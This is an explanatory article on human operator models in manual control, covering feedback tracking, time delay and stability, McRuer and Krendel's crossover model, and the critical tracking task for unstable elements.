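# Human operator models in manual control and the limits of human control bandwidth

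## How a person controls a machine through feedback

In manual control, a person steers a machine by watching what it does and continually correcting it. Drivers, pilots flying by hand and gunners in powered turrets all do this. Since the 1940s engineers have built mathematical models of the person, called human operator models, to predict how closely someone will keep a machine on target and when control will fail. Both depend largely on the person's control bandwidth, the range of frequencies over which they can reduce the error. That range has an upper limit mainly because a person's corrections always come a fraction of a second late.

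### A dot, a mark and a joystick

In one simple tracking task, a person uses a joystick to keep a dot on a fixed mark in the middle of a screen while a computer makes the dot drift to either side. The person sees how far the dot is from the mark and moves the stick, which changes the dot's motion and so the distance the person sees next. This cycle is a feedback loop, and the person who closes it is the operator. The distance from dot to mark is the error, and the drift the computer adds is the forcing function. The stick, the screen and the way the dot responds to the stick together make up the controlled element.

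McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, a review for NATO's aerospace research advisory group, treated compensatory tracking as the simplest manual control system. Engineers call it compensatory because the operator sees only the error and can only compensate for it. The review recorded a professional instructor pilot at this task, gripping a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger and watching the error on a cathode ray tube. The forcing function looked random, so the pilot had no pattern to learn. Real tasks usually give the operator more information. A driver, for example, sees the car, the lane and the road ahead. Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2017), in *Manual control cybernetics*, complain that their field has modelled this exceptional case and neglected the more typical ones. Still, compensatory tracking has by far the best data, and the field's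 vocabulary comes from it.

In one of the recordings, the stick set the speed of the dot, and the trace of the pilot's stick looked like a copy of the error trace, rescaled and delayed by 0.14 seconds. The scale factor is the operator's gain, or how far the operator moves the stick per millimetre of error. Gain and delay together give the operator's describing function, the linear part of the measured response. The stick trace also had small random wiggles, called the remnant, that no scaling or shifting of the error could reproduce.

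A describing function depends on the situation as well as the person, so the same pilot will show a different one if the experimenter changes the forcing function or the controlled element. This is why engineers distinguish it from a transfer function, the fixed rule that connects input and output in a linear machine. According to *Manual Control II*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, people come closest to linear behaviour when the input is random, which is another reason to use the random-looking drift.

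### Slow drifts and fast drifts

Suppose the drift is a smooth sway from side to side, and the operator steers the dot back at 2.5 millimetres per second for every millimetre of error. The gain around the loop, from error to stick to dot, is the size of the correction relative to the error. Because the stick sets a speed, a slower sway leaves more time for the correction to build up. The gain is 2.5 divided by the frequency of the sway in radians per second, where one full cycle is 6.28 radians.

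At 0.25 radians per second, or one sway every 25 seconds, the gain is 10, and the operator removes about nine-tenths of the drift. At 25 radians per second, or four sways a second, the gain is 0.1, and the operator hardly changes the error. The gain is one at 2.5 radians per second, which is called the crossover frequency. The error there is already about as large as the drift, so control is useful only at lower frequencies.

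A frequency response lists such gains at every frequency, along with how far the output lags the input at each. If the operator responded instantly, a higher gain would improve control. Quadrupling the gain would raise the crossover frequency from 2.5 to 10 radians per second.

### Why delay turns correction into oscillation

In this example, the operator has a delay of 0.2 seconds, within the 0.1 to 0.25 seconds that MIT OpenCourseWare lists as typical. The dot starts on the mark and jumps 10 millimetres to the right at time zero. The operator keeps the stick still for the first 0.2 seconds, and after that always steers according to the error of 0.2 seconds earlier.

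The low gain of 2.5 works well. The dot is 5 millimetres from the mark after 0.4 seconds and just over 1 millimetre from it after 0.6 seconds. After 0.8 seconds, it has overshot by only 0.2 millimetres.

With a gain of 10, the dot gets back to the mark after 0.3 seconds. But the operator is still responding to the original 10 millimetres and driving the dot leftward at 100 millimetres per second, so it ends up 15 millimetres to the left of the mark. The correction for that also comes late, and before 0.9 seconds the dot is 21 millimetres to the right. Each swing is larger than the last, though the operator is always steering against the error as it was 0.2 seconds earlier.

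Whether an oscillation dies out depends on the lag and gain around the loop. When a stick sets a dot's speed, the dot's back-and-forth movement lags the stick's by a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees. The operator's 0.2-second delay adds more lag, which grows with frequency because the delay takes up a larger share of a shorter cycle. When the total lag reaches 180 degrees, the correction arrives half a cycle late and adds to the swing it should oppose. If the gain around the loop is one or more at that frequency, the oscillation never dies out.

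The phase margin says how many degrees remain before this happens, measured at the crossover frequency. For this loop:

phase margin = 90° − 57.3° × (crossover frequency × delay)

The gentle operator has a phase margin of about 61 degrees, while the aggressive one has a margin of minus 25 degrees. Setting the margin to zero gives the stability limit in McRuer and Krendel, so crossover frequency times delay must stay below π/2, or about 1.57. A delay of 0.2 seconds therefore limits the crossover frequency to 7.9 radians per second. At exactly that frequency, the dot would oscillate forever with a period of 0.8 seconds, four times the delay. Practical operators have to stay well below the limit because a loop with a small positive margin is stable but still oscillates several times before it settles.

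### Position, velocity and acceleration control

So far the stick has set the dot's speed. This is one of three standard controlled elements, which differ in what a steady stick deflection does.

| Controlled element | A steady deflection produces | Everyday example | Lag of the element itself | How the operator responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position control | a fixed position | computer mouse and cursor | 0° | to the accumulated error |
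| Velocity control | a constant speed | steering wheel and the car's heading | 90° | to the error |
| Acceleration control | a steadily growing speed | steering wheel and the car's place in its lane | 180° | to how fast the error is changing |

The steering wheel appears twice because the type of control depends on what the driver is trying to control. Holding the wheel slightly turned changes the car's heading at a steady rate, which is velocity control. The car's sideways speed depends on its heading, so it keeps growing while the wheel is held over. Straightening the wheel leaves the car travelling across the lane at an angle, and the driver has to turn the other way to line it up again. McRuer and Krendel's driving example is lateral path control by a driver who has only position cues, such as lane markings, and little view of the road ahead.

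The lag column shows why acceleration control is hard. The element alone uses up all 180 degrees before the operator's delay is added. An operator who pushed in proportion to the error with no delay would make the dot swing back and forth indefinitely, like a weight on a spring, and any delay would make the swings grow. The operator has to brake the dot before it reaches the mark, which means responding to how fast the error is changing as well as to its size. Engineers call this lead, and it offsets some of the lag.

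Generating lead adds to the pilot's work and slows the response. When the pilot in the recordings moved from velocity to acceleration control, the delay rose from 0.14 to 0.43 seconds, and the output showed an almost regular oscillation that was absent from the forcing function. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, pilots dislike having to generate lead and give poor ratings to acceleration control and anything more sluggish.

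Position control requires the opposite adjustment. In this recording, from a different subject who was a relatively untrained non-pilot, the stick trace resembled a running total of the error, so the operator was smoothing. The subject tracked the target very accurately, but the output had more jitter than under velocity control because nothing between the hand and the dot filtered out the remnant.

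### Growth rate and time to double

A dot under velocity control stays where it is when the operator centres the stick and the drift stops. Some processes do not. A broom balanced on a palm falls faster the further it leans, and an oversteering car above a certain critical speed veers off in a similar way. In the simplest case the deviation grows at a speed proportional to its own size:

speed of deviation = λ × deviation

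The constant λ (lambda) is the growth rate per second. Without correction, a starting deviation x₀ grows to x₀e^(λt) after t seconds, so it doubles every 0.693/λ seconds.

McRuer and Krendel's pilot also kept control of an element of this kind with a growth rate of 2 per second. At that rate, an uncorrected error doubles in 0.693/2, or about 0.35 seconds. A dot 1 millimetre off the mark would be 4 millimetres off after 0.7 seconds and 55 millimetres off after two seconds. Delay is especially harmful here because the error keeps growing until the correction takes effect, by almost half in 0.2 seconds.

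The pilot's delay with the runaway dot came out at 0.07 seconds, which is surprisingly short and raises the question of what kind of quantity the delay is.

### Reaction time and effective time delay

Simple reaction time, the familiar measure of human slowness, is the shortest time in which a person can respond to a single event, such as by pressing a button when a light comes on. In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton measured visual reaction times below 190 milliseconds in young subjects, according to *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015). Recent large studies have found longer times that vary between laboratories, partly because computer hardware and software add delays.

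Reaction time and the delay in tracking are both fractions of a second, but they measure different things. Reaction time runs from the onset of an event to the start of the person's response. In continuous tracking the hand is already moving and there is no onset to time from, so the analyst looks for the time shift that best aligns the input and response traces. McRuer and Krendel define this effective time delay as the sum of the operator's pure delays and fast lags, including muscle lag, minus any fast leads. Because the leads are subtracted, the effective delay can be shorter than the time a signal takes to get from eye to hand.

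The delay also varies with the task. The pilot's delays were 0.14, 0.43 and 0.07 seconds for the three elements, but these values are somewhat uncertain because they come from one person and were estimated by sliding traces over each other by eye. Fits to frequency-response data gave 0.18, 0.33 and 0.13 seconds for the same elements, a narrower range with the same ranking. A faster forcing function also shortens the delay, which McRuer and Krendel attribute mainly to tenser muscles.

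For velocity control, the fitted delay happens to be close to Galton's reaction time, so substituting one for the other causes little error. For acceleration control, the reaction time of 0.19 seconds puts the stability limit at 8.3 radians per second, while the fitted delay of 0.33 seconds puts it at 4.8, so an analyst who used the reaction time would overestimate the operator's stability margin. An effective delay can also be a poor estimate of reaction time. A pilot tracked an unstable dot with an effective delay of 0.13 seconds, but nobody should expect a driver to brake for a sudden obstacle that quickly.

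### From gun turrets to pilot models

The idea of describing a person with a gain and a delay met early scepticism. McRuer and Krendel recount that, before the Second World War, the British researchers W. Crowley and Sylvia Skan judged a mathematical treatment of piloted flight almost impossible, because a pilot who flew one machine by certain rules would change them for the next. Pilots do adapt in this way, but McRuer and Krendel considered the lack of a mature theory of feedback control a bigger obstacle. That theory arrived in the early 1940s, just as the armed forces were acquiring complex weapons that worked only with a person in the loop.

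Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer at Metropolitan-Vickers in England, made the first measurements. The company designed gun controls by frequency response, and Tustin explained its methods in a 1942 lecture, according to *The Development of Control Engineering in Britain*. He then asked whether the same mathematics could describe the gun layer, the man who kept a power-driven gun on a moving target. He looked for the linear law that came closest to relating the error the layer saw to his movement of the handle. In the useful approximation he found, the speed of the handle depended, after a delay, on the error and its rate of change. The real movements were also jerky and partly haphazard. The describing function, which is the linear approximation, and the remnant, which is the part of the response it leaves out, both go back to this work. Researchers at the MIT Radiation Laboratory and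 at Aberdeen Proving Ground in the United States independently made similar assumptions in studies of gun tracking.

Psychologists came to the problem through the same war. Britain's Medical Research Council set up personnel research committees for the armed services in 1939. In *World War II and other historical influences*, Waterson (2011) traces the modern study of people at work in Britain largely to such groups and counts Kenneth Craik of Cambridge among the field's key figures. Craik also treated the operator as an engineering system, but one that makes corrections in separate steps.

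After the war the US Navy and Air Force paid for measurements on pilots, and Jerome Elkind wrote a doctoral thesis at MIT that Mulder and colleagues rank with Tustin's work as pioneering. In 1957 McRuer and Krendel gathered the results into a report, *Dynamic Response of Human Operators*, with models that predicted how a pilot would adapt to a given machine. Such adaptation had earlier seemed to rule out a theory. By 1974 McRuer and Krendel thought that, for some simple loops, most of what there was to learn about the operator's inputs and outputs was already known.

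### Questions to ask about a loop

Judging whether a person can control a process first requires knowing how fast the process moves. For a stable process, this means comparing the frequencies in the forcing function with the crossover frequency the operator can reach. For an unstable process, it means knowing the growth rate.

The operator's delay is only part of the time a correction takes. A screen that adds 0.1 seconds to an operator's 0.2-second delay lowers the stability limit from 7.9 to 5.2 radians per second. The number of corrections per second also matters if people make them one at a time, as Craik thought. If a deviation grows exponentially at a rate of 2 per second and the operator makes only two corrections a second, it grows by a factor of 2.7 between one correction and the next.

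How well an operator controls a machine may depend considerably on what they can see. If they see only the error, meaning the difference between the target and the machine's output, they cannot tell which one moved. Seeing the target's future path lets them start a movement early and cancel some of the delay.

Even a skilled operator cannot compensate for too little control authority. Suppose the runaway dot has a growth rate of 2 per second and full stick moves it at 20 millimetres per second. When the dot is 10 millimetres from the mark, it is moving away at 20 millimetres per second, so full stick can only hold it there. Beyond that distance, the operator cannot bring it back. An operator with a 0.2-second delay must react before the dot is 6.7 millimetres out, because it will go from there to 10 millimetres by the time the stick moves.

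## Predicting tracking performance with the crossover model

Comparing a forcing function with the operator's crossover frequency helps only if an engineer can estimate that frequency before anyone has flown the machine. The same pilot responds differently to every controlled element, but the differences follow a pattern. Operators respond to the accumulated error under position control, to the error itself under velocity control, and to its rate of change under acceleration control. Each response offsets the machine's behaviour, so operator and machine together act much like an integrator with a delay. An integrator's output is a running total of its input, just as the dot's position under velocity control is a running total of the control input.

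### One equation for the whole loop

McRuer and Krendel call this finding the crossover model and write it as:

operator × controlled element ≈ (ωc / jω) × e^(−jωτ)

Here ω is the frequency of a sway in radians per second, ωc is the crossover frequency, τ is the effective time delay, and j is the square root of minus one, which engineers use to represent lag. The first factor is the integrator, with a gain of ωc/ω and the 90-degree lag of velocity control. The second factor is the delay, which adds lag without changing the gain.

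This equation also describes the earlier example of a dot with a gain of 2.5 divided by the frequency, steered by an operator with a 0.2-second delay. The stability limit from that example, ωcτ = π/2, and its phase margin, 90° − 57.3° × ωcτ, therefore apply to any machine to which an operator has adapted in this way.

In one of McRuer and Krendel's recordings, the pilot adapted to dynamics similar to the roll of a conventional aircraft. The stick set a roll rate, but the rate took about a third of a second to build up. The pilot added almost exactly enough lead to cancel this lag, leaving an integrator with a delay of 0.16 seconds. Operators also adapt to the machine's sensitivity. If a designer doubles it, they halve their own gain, and the crossover frequency stays the same.

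The equation is accurate only near the crossover frequency, and it describes the gain better than the lag. Inaccuracy at other frequencies matters less, because at much lower frequencies the gain around the loop is so high that the tracking error is small whatever the exact gain, and at much higher ones the operator has little effect. *Objective evaluation of human manual control adaptation boundaries using a cybernetic approach* (Lu, 2018) also found that the crossover region matters most, using a simulated operator controlling the pitch of a small jet with 505 variants of its dynamics. Tracking and operator behaviour were most sensitive to changes near 3 radians per second, in the crossover region, and much less sensitive elsewhere. Lu tuned the simulation using tests with people at 1, 3 and 7 radians per second, but checked the final adaptation boundaries against people only at 1 radian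 per second.

It is less clear why people settle on this form. Bachelder and Aponso (2021), in *Operational basis for crossover model conformance during compensatory tracking*, see little justification for it beyond sound engineering practice. To explain it, they argue that a skilled pilot trades workload against accuracy, and they relate workload to the product of the speeds of the error and the stick.

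### Measuring the operator inside the loop

To measure a describing function, an experimenter uses a sum of perhaps ten sine waves of different frequencies as the forcing function. The sum looks random to the operator, but the experimenter knows which frequencies it contains. Each sine wave completes a whole number of cycles during the run. Afterwards, the experimenter extracts the components of the error and the stick movement at each of those frequencies. The amplitude of the stick movement divided by that of the error is the operator's gain at that frequency, and the phase shift between them is the lag. Stick movement at other frequencies belongs to the remnant.

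With a continuous random input, the analyst uses cross-spectra instead. A cross-spectrum measures how strongly two signals move together at each frequency, and with what lag. The operator's describing function is then:

operator = (cross-spectrum of input and stick) / (cross-spectrum of input and error)

Comparing the stick directly with the error can give a badly wrong estimate of the operator's response, because the operator's random stick movements also pass through the machine and come back as error. If the forcing function is weak, most of the error comes from these movements, and dividing stick by error gives the inverse of the machine's response with the sign reversed, which the analyst then mistakes for the operator's response. McRuer and Krendel consider this perhaps the most common pitfall in the method. Using the forcing function as a reference helps because the operator's random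 movements are unrelated to it.

Once the gains and lags are known, fitting the crossover model means choosing the values of ωc and τ that best fit the data around crossover. Jackson (1967) automated this step in *Measuring Human Performance with a Parameter Tracking Version of the Crossover Model*. An electronic model of the loop received the same input as the operator, and a circuit kept adjusting the model's crossover frequency and delay to reduce the difference between the two outputs. The estimates took about a minute to settle, so Jackson averaged them over the second minute of each two-minute run.

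Jackson then calculated spectra from some of the same recordings as a check. The two methods agreed very well around crossover in fourteen of the sixteen comparisons. Jackson also concluded that the crossover model, which has only two adjustable numbers, described the loop nearly as well as the best possible linear model with constant parameters.

When the input contained little above 1 radian per second, Jackson's program could not calculate the spectra accurately near crossover, because the input's power there was less than a thousandth of its peak. A forcing function therefore needs some power at the frequencies of interest, but adding fast components can change how the person behaves. McRuer's group used high-frequency sines that were extremely small but still measurable, so they did not make the task much harder.

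### The people behind the numbers

By 1974 McRuer and Krendel could draw on nineteen sets of experiments, going back to Tustin's work on gun turrets. Results from different laboratories agreed well for the same controlled element, and most of the remaining differences came from the forcing function or the type of stick.

The operators, however, were pilots or well-coordinated people with simulator experience, all of them male, highly motivated, thoroughly trained and giving the task their full attention. The experimenters also kept out heat, vibration and other disturbances. McRuer and Krendel accept that this choice of operators and conditions makes the crossover frequencies higher and the delays shorter than in ordinary flying. The values therefore show what a good operator can do in favorable conditions.

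With training, the crossover frequencies of Jackson's subjects rose and their delays fell. The subjects were men who had never done a tracking task, and they practised for ten days, with fifteen two-minute trials a day. Individuals differed widely at every stage.

Even trained pilots differ in how they respond, but mostly where the differences do little harm. McRuer and Krendel report that a pilot's response varied a lot from run to run at low frequencies but very little around crossover, where a change would have affected accuracy and stability.

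### Rules for a loop nobody has tested

McRuer and Krendel condensed these measurements into adjustment rules, which let an engineer predict ωc and τ from the machine and the forcing function.

The engineer begins with the operator's equalization, the smoothing or lead that the operator adds to suit the machine. It should make the loop gain inversely proportional to frequency near crossover, keep the gain high at low frequencies, and leave the loop stable over a wide range of operator gains. Velocity control requires no added smoothing or lead, while acceleration control requires lead starting at a low frequency.

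The equalization determines the base delay, which is the effective delay the operator would have if the forcing function were extremely slow. Averages over many experiments range from about 0.3 seconds for an operator who only smooths the error to 0.8 seconds for one who has to respond to its acceleration. Responding to acceleration is of little practical use because pilots find it exhausting and cannot keep it up for long.

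A faster forcing function shortens the delay, so the engineer then subtracts about 0.08 seconds for each radian per second of input bandwidth, the frequency up to which the forcing function has substantial power. For an input bandwidth of 2.5 radians per second, the engineer subtracts 0.2 seconds from the base delay.

The crossover frequency follows from the base delay before this subtraction. McRuer and Krendel noticed that small signals keep circulating around the loop even without a forcing function, as long as the operator is actively controlling. They took this to mean that the loop then has, on average, a phase margin of zero. For a loop that follows the crossover model, this gives:

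basic crossover frequency = 1.57 / base delay

According to the rules, a faster forcing function hardly changes the crossover frequency but shortens the delay, which creates a phase margin. In radians, the margin is 0.08 × input bandwidth × basic crossover frequency. Operators therefore move further from instability as the task speeds up.

These steps apply to inputs whose power is roughly even up to a cutoff and then drops steeply. For inputs that tail off more gradually, the engineer finds the crossover frequency that minimises the mean squared error.

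### Two cases in numbers

In one set of measurements, McRuer and Krendel's operators tracked an input extending to 2.5 radians per second. Under velocity control the fitted crossover frequency was 4.75 radians per second and the delay 0.18 seconds. Under acceleration control the values were 3.25 radians per second and 0.33 seconds. The phase margins are:

velocity control: 90° − 57.3° × (4.75 × 0.18) = 41°

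acceleration control: 90° − 57.3° × (3.25 × 0.33) = 29°

Both loops are stable, but the acceleration loop is more prone to oscillate, as the pilot's trace in the earlier recording showed.

The same numbers give the tracking error. Its usual measure is the root mean square, or rms, which is the square root of the average squared error. At a low frequency ω, the error is about ω/ωc times the size of the input. Squaring this and averaging over all frequencies up to the input bandwidth ωi gives what McRuer and Krendel call the one-third law:

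(rms error / rms input)² ≈ ⅓ × (ωi / ωc)²

For velocity control, the ratio 2.5/4.75 is 0.53, and the rms error is 30 percent of the input. For acceleration control, the ratio is 0.77, and the error is 44 percent.

However, the law is an approximation that omits the delay. Averaging the full crossover equation over the same input gives the figures in the last two rows of this table.

| | Velocity control | Acceleration control |
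|---|---|---|
| Crossover frequency | 4.75 rad/s | 3.25 rad/s |
| Effective time delay | 0.18 s | 0.33 s |
| Phase margin | 41° | 29° |
| Rms error by the one-third law | 30% of input | 44% of input |
| Rms error by the full equation | 32% of input | 56% of input |
| Error left from a sway at 2.5 rad/s | 58% of the sway | 113% of the sway |

The shortcut works well for velocity control but underestimates the error for acceleration control. With acceleration control, the operator's late corrections increase the error at the fastest part of the input, 2.5 radians per second, making it larger than it would be with no control at all. Neither calculation includes the remnant, which adds error, so real operators' errors are somewhat larger than both calculated values.

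One can also run the adjustment rules backwards on these cases. Adding 0.2 seconds to each fitted delay gives base delays of 0.38 and 0.53 seconds, from which the rules predict crossover frequencies of 4.1 and 3.0 radians per second. The fitted values are 15 and 10 percent higher. The predictions are close enough for a first design, though this is a mild test because it starts from the measured delays.

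### Where operators depart from the rules

Jackson provided a harder test by comparing the results of the newly trained subjects with McRuer's earlier averages. The phase margins below follow from the crossover frequencies and delays.

| Controlled element | Data | Input bandwidth (rad/s) | Crossover frequency (rad/s) | Delay (s) | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | McRuer | 1.5 | 4.6 | 0.24 | 27° |
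| | | 2.5 | 4.7 | 0.18 | 42° |
| | | 4 | 5.0 | 0.12 | 56° |
| Velocity | Jackson | 1 | 5.9 | 0.224 | 15° |
| | | 2 | 5.5 | 0.208 | 24° |
| | | 4 | 4.8 | 0.155 | 48° |
| Acceleration | McRuer | 1.5 | 3.2 | 0.385 | 19° |
| | | 2.5 | 3.3 | 0.335 | 27° |
| | | 4 | 1.8 | 0.26 | 63° |
| Acceleration | Jackson | 1 | 4.7 | 0.318 | 4° |
| | | 2 | 3.4 | 0.356 | 21° |
| | | 4 | 2.1 | 0.416 | 39° |

Jackson's subjects did not follow two of the rules. Their crossover frequency fell steadily as the input became faster, although it should have stayed about the same. Elkind had seen a similar fall earlier. Under acceleration control, their delay also grew when it should have shrunk. Jackson could not tell whether the subjects or the set-up caused these differences. There were only three subjects for each controlled element, their sticks differed from McRuer's, and they tracked filtered noise instead of a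 sum of sines.

McRuer's averages do not fit the rules exactly either. From the slowest input to the fastest, the delay shrinks by about 0.05 seconds for each radian per second of input bandwidth, compared with 0.08 in the rule.

The rules predict the phase margin better. It rises with input bandwidth in all four series, and for Jackson's slowest input under acceleration control it is only 4 degrees, close to the zero that McRuer and Krendel assumed. So the rules seem to predict how close to instability operators are willing to go, even where they are wrong about the combination of gain and delay that produces that margin. But a crossover frequency predicted from the rules could easily be off by a fifth for a particular group of people.

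### Crossover regression

The largest change in the table is in McRuer's acceleration data, where the crossover frequency dropped from 3.3 to 1.8 radians per second when the input bandwidth rose from 2.5 to 4. McRuer and Krendel call this crossover regression. Operators lower their gain when the forcing function becomes too fast. According to the rules, this begins once the input bandwidth nears 0.8 times the basic crossover frequency.

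For acceleration control, with a basic crossover frequency of about 3 radians per second, the threshold is about 2.4 radians per second, so the worked case with an input bandwidth of 2.5 was already on the edge of regression. For velocity control, the threshold is between 3.3 and 3.8 radians per second, depending on whether one uses the predicted or the fitted crossover frequency. However, McRuer's operators still had a crossover frequency of 5.0 with an input extending to 4, so the 0.8 ratio is a warning level that some operators can exceed without lowering their crossover frequency.

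The threshold exists because late corrections add to a fast sway. In the crossover equation, the error is larger than the input at any frequency where 2ω × sin(ωτ) exceeds ωc. In the two worked cases this happens above 3.8 and 2.3 radians per second, or 0.8 and 0.7 of the crossover frequency. McRuer and Krendel argue that when much of the input lies in this range, raising the gain increases the total error, and the best gain would in theory be zero, which means letting go of the stick. In practice, operators need some gain to keep the machine under control.

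McRuer's averages suggest that this explanation is incomplete. With a crossover frequency of 1.8 radians per second, a delay of 0.26 seconds and an input spread evenly over frequencies up to 4 radians per second, the crossover equation gives an rms error of about 106 percent of the input. If the operators had kept the crossover frequency at 3.3 radians per second with the same delay, the error would have been about 97 percent. By this estimate, lowering the gain did not make them more accurate, but it raised the phase margin from 41 to 63 degrees, and gentler stick movements presumably took less effort. That would fit the trade between workload and accuracy that Bachelder and Aponso describe, though the estimate is not conclusive because it relies on averages and leaves out the remnant.

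The operator cannot cancel the fast part of a disturbance and, because of regression, corrects less of the slow part while trying to. In the same example, a slow sway at 0.5 radians per second leaves an error of 15 percent at the higher crossover frequency and 28 percent at the lower one.

### The precision model

Some questions need more detail than two numbers can give, such as whether a heavier stick would make a pilot oscillate. For these McRuer and Krendel use the precision model, which describes the operator separately from the machine:

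operator = Kp × (TL jω + 1)/(TI jω + 1) × e^(−jωτ) × low-frequency term × muscle term

Kp is the operator's gain. The fraction is the equalization, where TL sets the amount of lead and TI sets the amount of smoothing. The delay τ in this equation covers only the operator's pure delay, because the muscles have their own term. Mulder and colleagues note that the muscle term produces a distinctive peak in the measured response at about 2 to 4 cycles per second, above which the response dies away.

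The low-frequency term accounts for a small extra lag that appears in most of the data when the input moves slowly. Including it lowers the phase margin by only about one degree in the velocity case, but by about six degrees in the acceleration case, from 29 to 23. Later researchers have often left it out and simplified the muscle model as well.

The precision model's extra detail requires an analyst to estimate more parameters from the same noisy recording. The crossover model is usually enough to predict error and stability in a simple tracking task. The precision model becomes useful when the analyst is studying the stick, the muscles or very slow corrections.

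### The assumption of an unchanging operator

Both models assume that a person's gain and delay stay the same throughout a run. Mulder and colleagues think this assumption is as serious a limitation as the field's reliance on compensatory tracking. To get a clear describing function, experimenters train people until they stop improving and then average over a long recording, which hides any adjustments a person makes during it.

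Mulder and colleagues argue that, as automation spreads, the ability to make those adjustments is often the only reason to keep a person in the control loop. The important moments are then the few seconds after a part fails, the road narrows or an autopilot returns control. A model of an operator who has already adapted can predict how well a pilot will fly a damaged aircraft after getting used to it, but not whether the pilot will manage to adapt.

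They also point out that nobody has properly tested the assumption, even for steady tasks. A method that fits constant parameters will return constant parameters even if the operator's behavior varied. Some of what counts as remnant might be moment-to-moment changes in that behavior.

The measurements still hold despite this criticism. Engineers can use the average behaviour of a trained person on a steady task to predict average error, and different laboratories have reproduced that behaviour. But the criticism limits where the models can be used, especially in emergencies, when control is most likely to fail.

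As a remedy, Mulder and colleagues propose a model whose parameters can change during the run. An analyst would first identify which parts of the operator's response vary, assuming as little as possible about how they vary, and then fit a model that includes those changes. In their example, the controlled element changed from roughly velocity control to roughly acceleration control about 40 seconds into a compensatory task. They estimated the operator's gains with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that updates its estimate with each new measurement.

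After the change, the operator's gain on the error fell and the gain on its rate of change rose, as the crossover model predicts. But the adjustment came later than the theoretical optimum. The gain estimates also differed between the three runs and drifted even when the machine was not changing. It is hard to know how much of that drift came from the operator and how much from noise in the method.

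Jackson had met the same difficulty fifty years earlier. The automatic fitting circuit could in principle follow a changing operator, but a sudden jerk of the stick disrupted its estimates. Slowing the circuit down smoothed them but resulted in time constants of 15 to 20 seconds, far too long to track a pilot's reaction to a failure.

*Stochastic Description of Dynamical Traps in Human Control* (2025) drops the assumption that the operator controls continuously. Its operator switches at random between actively correcting and doing nothing, with probabilities that depend on how badly the system needs a correction. This resembles ordinary driving more than a laboratory task does. However, the model treats the need for correction as given and does not include how the operator's own actions change it, so it cannot yet replace the crossover model for predicting error.

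Bonner and Kirchner (2026), in *Human as an Actuator Dynamic Model Identification*, reduce the amount of data required. They fitted a pilot model to six 15-second runs in which a pilot flew a simulated drone to a marker 10 or 20 metres away, choosing the parameters that best reproduced the drone's path. In their example, a model fitted to the stick movements alone never brought the drone to the marker, although the pilot did. Short runs like these could suit brief tasks, but the method still gives one constant set of parameters for all six runs.

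*Passivity-based Semi-autonomous Rotational Motion Navigation for Rigid-body Networks* (2026) also uses a fixed linear operator model, but with two error signals and two outputs. In one of its two test settings, the fit was 69 percent on the data used to build the model and 66 percent on data held back for checking. The small drop suggests that the model was not merely fitting noise. But the machine did not change partway through that experiment or the drone runs, so neither shows how long a person would need to adjust to such a change.

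## Finding the fastest instability a person can stabilize

The crossover model assumes that the operator keeps control and predicts the size of the tracking error. If the controlled element is unstable, an engineer also needs to know whether the operator can keep control at all. In the 1960s, engineers at Systems Technology, a California company, devised a test that finds the fastest-growing instability a person can control.

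### The critical tracking task

Jex, McDonnell and Phatak (1966), in *A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research*, used an unstable element of the same kind as the runaway dot. The operator has to stabilize it while its growth rate rises. The critical score is the growth rate at which the operator loses control.

Allen and Jex describe a typical set-up in *Visual-Motor Response of Crewmen During a Simulated 90-Day Space Mission*. The operator uses a stiff, force-sensing stick to hold a glowing horizontal line on a reference mark. The trial ends when the line runs off the screen. There is no forcing function, because tremor and unsteadiness in the operator's hand are enough to set the line moving. Each trial takes about a minute and gives one number.

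With this element, the operator can do little except respond in proportion to the error, after the effective time delay. Jex and colleagues checked this against measured describing functions and concluded that the score depends mainly on the delay.

### Why growth rate times delay must stay below one

Suppose the line drifts away at λ times its deviation, and the operator pushes it back at k times the deviation of τ seconds earlier:

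speed of deviation = λ × (deviation now) − k × (deviation τ seconds ago)

Without a delay, any gain k above λ would bring the line back. With a delay, k must still exceed λ, because a smaller gain cannot overcome the drift. But if k is too large, the line oscillates, as the stable dot did.

The phase margin shows how much room is left between these two failures. The runaway line lags the stick by almost 180 degrees when it moves slowly, and by closer to the 90 degrees of velocity control when it moves fast. At a crossover frequency ωc, this leaves arctan(ωc/λ) degrees before the lag reaches 180, and the operator's delay uses up part of that:

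phase margin = arctan(ωc/λ) − 57.3° × (ωc × τ)

At low frequencies, arctan(ωc/λ) is very nearly 57.3° × ωc/λ. At higher frequencies it is always smaller than that. So the margin can be positive only if ωc/λ is larger than ωcτ, which gives the limit:

λ × τ < 1

For an operator with a delay of 0.15 seconds, the growth rate must stay below 1/0.15, or about 6.7 per second. At that rate a deviation doubles in 0.10 seconds. The loop becomes fragile well before this point, as the same equations show for a delay of 0.15 seconds:

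| Growth rate (per second) | Time to double | Lowest workable gain k | Highest workable gain k | Largest possible phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 s | 2 | 9.2 | 31° |
| 4 | 0.17 s | 4 | 8.1 | 11° |
| 6 | 0.12 s | 6 | 7.0 | 1° |
| 6.7 | 0.10 s | none | none | 0° |

In Allen and Jex's apparatus, the stick became more powerful as the growth rate rose, so operators did not have to push harder just to keep up. But they had to keep their own gain within a narrower range as the growth rate rose. At a growth rate of 2, they could vary their gain by a factor of 4.6 without losing control of the line. At 6, they could vary it by a factor of less than 1.2.

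### What rate information and prediction could add

In theory, an operator who also responds to how fast the error is changing can stabilize faster elements. If the operator responds in proportion to the error plus T times its rate of change, this adds 57.3° × ωcT of phase lead at low frequencies, so the condition relaxes to τ < 1/λ + T.

T cannot be made as large as the operator likes. For fast movements, the element's response shrinks in proportion to frequency while the response to rate grows in proportion to it. The two effects cancel, and the gain around the loop levels off at k × T. The lag from the delay keeps growing with frequency, so the loop will oscillate unless this gain is below one. Since k has to exceed λ, T must be less than 1/λ, and the limit becomes:

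λ × τ < 2

With a delay of 0.15 seconds, generating lead would allow a growth rate of up to 13.3 per second. But generating lead also lengthens the delay, and if the delay doubled to 0.3 seconds, the limit would fall back to 6.7 per second.

An operator who could predict perfectly would have no fixed limit. They would know the growth rate exactly and remember every push made during the last τ seconds, so they could work out where the line will be when the next push takes effect and steer by that position as if there were no delay.

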